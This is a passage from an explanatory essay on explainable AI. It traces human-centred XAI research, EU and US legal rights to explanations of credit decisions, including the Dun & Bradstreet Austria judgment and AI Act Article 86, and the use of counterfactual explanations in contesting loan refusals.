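Human-centred researchers could be accused of the same problem they complain about. The question bank came from interviews with designers, its design process came from one worked example, and the evidence for social transparency came from a mock-up and a story without figures. These are reasonable first steps, but none shows that people who receive the resulting explanations make better decisions.

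Eleven of the 253 papers in Suh and colleagues' data cited the 2017 paper by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg that called for explanations based on research into people. Six of the eleven included a human evaluation, about the same proportion as in the whole group. This is a small hint that researchers who cite the principle don't follow it more often, though eleven papers are too few to prove anything.

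The objection applies less to the wider field than to the workshops. Buçinca and colleagues used contrasts with people's usual choices, and Choudhury and colleagues used personal weights. Both groups turned a claim about recipients into a testable design. Each started from a specific finding about how people choose or explain, so a general framework is not a necessary first step.

### From single decisions to agents

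The questions at the workshops have changed with the technology. In 2022, Ehsan and colleagues added "when" to the questions of who, why and where. They cited a study in which doctors' willingness to consider a model's output varied with stress and fatigue, and suggested that a doctor might use one explanation during a busy shift and another when looking back on the case. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2023), Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues called for practical interventions that account for the harm explanations can do.

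Large language models then raised doubts about explainable AI's original aim of opening the "black box" to show how a model works. Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Reloaded* that this aim is increasingly unrealistic, especially for people without AI expertise, and that expectations of explanations should change. This makes social transparency more attractive, because recording how colleagues used a chatbot's answers, and which answers turned out to be wrong, does not require access to the model. The 2024 workshop also covered whether a language model that can answer "why" questions can really explain itself. Experiments in which models misjudged their own decision boundaries give reason to doubt that it can. The 2025 workshop addressed false statements by language models, audits, and public participation in the design of civic AI.

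The sixth workshop, in April 2026, was about agents, which are systems that plan several steps and use tools to carry them out. Its announcement, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2026), points out that users need to understand the chain of actions an agent could set off, the risks, and why a response takes time. The organisers admit that these needs are hard to meet even with their expanded frameworks.

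Counterfactual explanations have the same difficulty. Suppose an agent handles the loan application by fetching the applicant's bank statements, extracting her savings, running the lender's model and writing the letter. "With savings of 10 you would have received an offer" is true of the model. But if the agent fetched last year's statement, the change that matters is in the first step, because she would have received an offer with the current statement. To find that out, a program would have to change each step in turn and rerun the rest of the process, and the agent might choose different steps the second time. The applicant needs to know which statement the agent used, the officer needs a warning before the letter goes out, and the auditor needs a record of every step in enough cases to see whether the mistake recurs.

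## Legal rights to an explanation and the contesting of decisions

A lender that explains its decisions voluntarily can choose what to tell a refused applicant. The law restricts that choice, but lawyers disagreed for years about how much. In the European Union, they disagreed about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018.

### The right that seemed to be missing

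In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, she can express her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A right to an explanation appears only in recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. The European Parliament had proposed adding this right to the article itself, but the final text left it out.

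Article 15 lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Wachter and colleagues took this to mean a general description of the system. The same phrase appears in the articles on what organisations must tell people before processing their data, when there is not yet a decision to explain. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities supported this reading. Under it, a lender could comply by telling every customer that it scores applications on income and savings.

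Wachter and colleagues proposed filling the gap with counterfactual explanations. Organisations would give them for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even if a human was involved or the effects were minor. Each explanation reveals little about the model and nothing about other customers, so a lender would have less reason to object on grounds of trade secrets or privacy. This argument is less convincing when a lender gives many explanations, because a few well-chosen ones can reveal a simple model's whole rule.

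The right to contest was vague too. Wachter and colleagues described four ways an organisation might respond to a challenge. A person could decide the case afresh or with the computer's assessment in view, or the computer could decide again, with or without a person checking the data. Knowing the original reasons hardly matters if a person starts afresh, but it can matter a great deal if the computer will run again on the same data. If a person makes the new decision, however, it is no longer fully automated, so the applicant loses the protection of Article 22 against it.

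### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of the dispute about what someone in her position can demand.

The agency had sent CK a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that later heard her case said this information showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand. Another Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that the agency owed her a better explanation or a proper reason for withholding one. The agency sent nothing more, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the agency had already done enough.

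CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what the GDPR requires.

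The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest decisions effectively, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons, so the information must be good enough for that purpose. Wachter and colleagues had found no explicit link between the right to information and the right to contest, so their reading of the law is now out of date on its central point.

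The right still covers only fully automated decisions with significant effects. The Court had already loosened this limit for credit scores in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, when it ruled that a score can itself count as a decision if another company relies heavily on it. Otherwise, a credit agency could say that it had only calculated a score, while a phone operator using that score could say that a person had made the decision.

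In paragraph 59, the Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough to answer a request, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must still explain a complicated model. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used, and it must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied".

The word "actually" matters in CK's case because the score she received may have come from a different calculation than the one behind the refusal. If so, the agency has to give her the real profile and explain how it reached that result. A counterfactual explanation would also have to use the calculation behind the refusal. Otherwise, CK could learn how to improve a score that had nothing to do with the decision.

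### What the Court left open

Paragraph 62 of the judgment comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not use that term. Under that paragraph, the Vienna court could find that, for profiling like CK's, telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result is sufficiently transparent and intelligible. The judgment permits such an explanation but does not require it, and the Vienna court has to decide whether it would be enough.

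A single counterfactual might not be enough. The lender in the earlier example requires savings plus half of income to reach 25, in thousands of pounds, and refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5. If the lender tells her only that "with an income of 40 you would have received an offer", she learns how one change would have affected the result, but not that the lender also used her savings, which she needs to know under paragraph 61. A list of the data used, with a second counterfactual for savings, would come much closer to meeting the requirement. Even the formula might be acceptable for a rule this simple, since the Court objected only to complex ones.

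Paragraph 62 also doesn't specify which changes a company should describe. Depending on the distance formula, a search program might produce a statement about the applicant's income, her savings or both. All three statements could be accurate, but only some might help her find a mistake.

The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if it would compromise a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. In CK's case, a judge could examine other customers' scores without showing them to her. The Vienna court therefore still had to establish how the agency had reached the real result, what explanation CK should receive, and how much the agency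 could keep secret.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

EU member states had to apply the new Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can request human intervention, even when a loan officer makes the final decision. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of how the automated processing affected the decision. The borrower can also express a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

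For loans, this closes a gap in the GDPR, because a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve the computer's result. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because its definition of credit excludes contracts for continuing services, such as phone subscriptions, that customers pay for in instalments while they receive them.

The directive does not specify what form an explanation must take. A counterfactual could show the borrower how the assessment affected the decision, but she can also ask for a review, and for that she needs to know whether the lender's facts about her are correct.

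### Did the 2026 amendments delay Article 86?

The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk). The right applies when an organisation makes a decision based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

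Mondaq reports that the systems in Annex III include those used in employment, education and credit assessment. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little for refused borrowers. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the GDPR will continue to overshadow Article 86. The article could matter more to a job applicant whom a manager rejects after considering a system's assessment. The Consumer Credit Directive does not cover her, and the GDPR right may not either if the manager really made the decision.

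Before the amendments, a consumer guide from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The reasons given in the official text on EUR-Lex include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

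The amendments did not change the date from which Article 86 applies. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, shows that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date is unchanged.

It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A company could argue that no system in Annex III legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. A person affected by a decision could reply that Annex III already lists the relevant uses, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too. The text supports the earlier date, but a court might accept the company's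 argument.

The required content of the explanation is also unsettled. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the reasoning in CK's case should apply to Article 86, because both rights exist to help people use their other rights. BEUC wants companies to give explanations without waiting for a request. It also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as poor data or a lack of human oversight, and complain to the authorities. A counterfactual would not directly reveal either problem. These are a campaigning organisation's proposals and not settled law, but they show how much a legally useful explanation might have to include beyond a target income.

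### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before the current debate about AI. As of 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, still require this whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal, and must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

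The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A refused applicant might learn that her income was a principal reason, but not that an income of 40 would have been enough. In the internship experiment by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, reasons without targets left people freer to adapt their plans to the course timetable. But such reasons are less useful to someone who wants to know whether correcting an error would change the decision.

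The American duty applies whether or not a decision is fully automated, unlike the right in CK's case. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants find errors. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell her which agency supplied the report and that she can get a free copy and dispute its accuracy.

### Two responses to a refusal

Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision as wrong and have it corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues define it as the counterpart of recourse. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender was right to expect her not to repay and tries to change her circumstances, whereas one who contests the decision believes that she would have repaid and that the lender should change its decision without any change in her circumstances.

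Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the lender's own standards. They set aside challenges to those standards, such as the objection that an accurate prediction is discriminatory. A lender that aims to lend to people who will repay should want to correct its refusal of someone who would have repaid. This motive matters because people settle most such disputes by negotiation, not in court.

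A lender can't observe in advance whether someone will repay, so it has to accept some risk. The decision that an applicant's features justify is

d(x) = 1 if P(Y = 1 | X = x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

where 1 means approval and 0 refusal. X stands for the features that the lender uses, and x is the list of her true values for them. Y is 1 for someone who will repay and 0 for someone who will not. P(Y = 1 | X = x) is the true probability that a person with those values will repay, and τ (tau) is the highest probability that the lender still treats as too risky, so it approves only people above it. The lender's actual decision is

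d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

where x̃ is the list of values in its records and p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability. The refusal is open to challenge if d̂(x̃) differs from d(x). This can happen because the records are wrong, because the model's estimate is wrong, or both.

An applicant's features can justify refusing her a loan even if she would have repaid it. If the lender approves only people with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying and her chance is 70 per cent, its rule justifies a refusal. But seven in ten people with that chance would repay, and she may be one of them. To show that, she would need evidence beyond the features the lender used.

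### Why a nearby approval proves little

A counterfactual shows that the model would approve someone very similar to the refused applicant. People generally expect similar cases to get the same decision, so this looks like evidence of a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the two cases deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them. The proof does not establish which one, so the mistake may be the approval.

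In one example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not make anyone a better risk, so the model has probably made an error. But the refusal could still be correct, since the applicant might be a bad risk at either amount, and the error would then be in approving the larger request.

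The tree was also a poor model. It was right in 68 per cent of test cases, but 70 per cent of the customers in the data were good risks, so approving everyone would have done slightly better. This is a good reason for the lender to replace the model and review its decisions, but it does not show whether this applicant would repay.

Suppose each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals the true probability that she will repay, and the lender's approval threshold is 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses an applicant at 0.2 but approves her counterfactual at 0.26. The lender should refuse both, because their true chances of repaying are well below 0.5, so the counterfactual exposes a real error in the model but the error gives her no claim to a loan.

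The expectation that similar people get the same decision can also be wrong. A lender may have to refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old because only the adult can legally sign the contract. Every threshold separates people who are almost identical. The lender in the running example refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of £9,999 but approves one with the same income and savings of £10,000. If every such pair proved that the lender had made a mistake, no lender could use a threshold.

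Feature attribution has a similar weakness. If an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's score, the model's estimates are probably wrong for some applicants like her. But they could still be accurate enough to put her and everyone like her on the correct side of the threshold.

### Three grounds for changing the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices it has no good reason to prefer, such as the random starting point. For one applicant, 60 models refuse and 40 approve. If refusal is correct, 40 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 60 are wrong. At least 40 per cent of the models must therefore be wrong about her. In general,

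P(d̂(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ min{P(d̂(x) = 1), P(d̂(x) = 0)}

where the probabilities refer to models drawn at random from the training process, and min means the smaller of the two. The result assumes that the applicant's recorded data are correct.

The models' disagreement is a good reason for a human review, because it shows that her result depended partly on an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't prove that she should get the loan. The 40 per cent is the chance that a randomly chosen model misjudges her, not the chance that her refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, all 60 models that refuse her are right. Agreement among all 100 models wouldn't prove the decision correct either, because they could all make the same mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend choosing the models at random and without reference to the applicant, which would also stop either side from picking models that support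 its case.

Wrong data are a clearer ground for contesting a decision. A lender might have an old employment status, count the same debt twice, or attach a court judgment to the wrong person because two people share a name. If an applicant proves that the judgment belongs to someone else, and the lender's model approves her once the record is removed, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without questioning its own model. If the model still refuses her, the error needs correcting, but correcting it is not enough to change the decision.

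To find out, she needs to see the data the lender used and test the effect of correcting any errors in it. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend what-if access, which would let people submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the model's predictions.

The third ground is a fact that was missing from the model's input. A student whose essay a program flags for cheating might have handwritten notes and a version history that show how she wrote it. A loan applicant might be about to sell a house she inherited, although the form asks only about income and savings. The decision may have been reasonable given the available features, but the new fact can justify a different one. This is the strongest of the three grounds because it comes closest to showing whether the student cheated or the applicant would repay.

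Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible predictions from more information are, on average, at least as accurate as those from less. The proof assumes that the additional information is available for everyone, but in a real dispute a loan applicant will mention an inherited house and may leave out a new debt. The lender's model also cannot process a fact it was not built to use, so someone has to judge how much the inheritance matters, and the applicant has to persuade that person.

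Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The judgment in CK's case supports some of this. The Court confirmed that people can obtain their own data and check its accuracy, and its remark about varying the data points towards what-if access. The right to express a point of view would mean little if nobody had to consider new facts. But the judgment does not require a company to train extra models and report how often they disagree, so that part of the argument remains a proposal.

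### Do counterfactuals help people contest?

Wachter and colleagues wrote that one aim of counterfactual explanations is to give people grounds for contesting a decision. The argument by Freiesleben and colleagues shows that a counterfactual cannot provide those grounds on its own, because a refusal is not necessarily wrong just because a slightly different application would have been approved. A counterfactual may still help a person find evidence or show why that evidence matters.

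If the lender has recorded an income of 30 for an applicant who earns 42, a counterfactual with an income of 40 helps her spot the error. It also suggests that correcting the figure would reverse the decision, since this lender's score rises with income. She could prove the error with her payslips, but she could not learn from them how correcting it would affect the decision. If a model's score can fall as income rises, the lender would have to run the application again at exactly 42 to find out whether the decision changes.

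An applicant can contest a decision based on wrong data by showing that the model would have decided differently with her true data, which is a counterfactual claim. The nearest counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would change the decision, helps her only if it happens to involve the feature that is wrong. If she could enter her own figures into the model and see the result, she would not have to depend on the counterfactual the program provides.

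Counterfactuals can also support the moral and legal objections that Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. If a model refuses a woman a loan but would approve it if only her recorded sex were changed, the model has treated her differently because of her sex. She can object to that without proving that she would have repaid the loan.

Lenders may resist what-if access because each answer reveals something about the model. A compromise could be based on the Court's procedure for trade secrets. An applicant could give her corrected data to a data protection authority, which would have the lender run them through the model that made the original decision. The authority would then tell her only whether the result changed.
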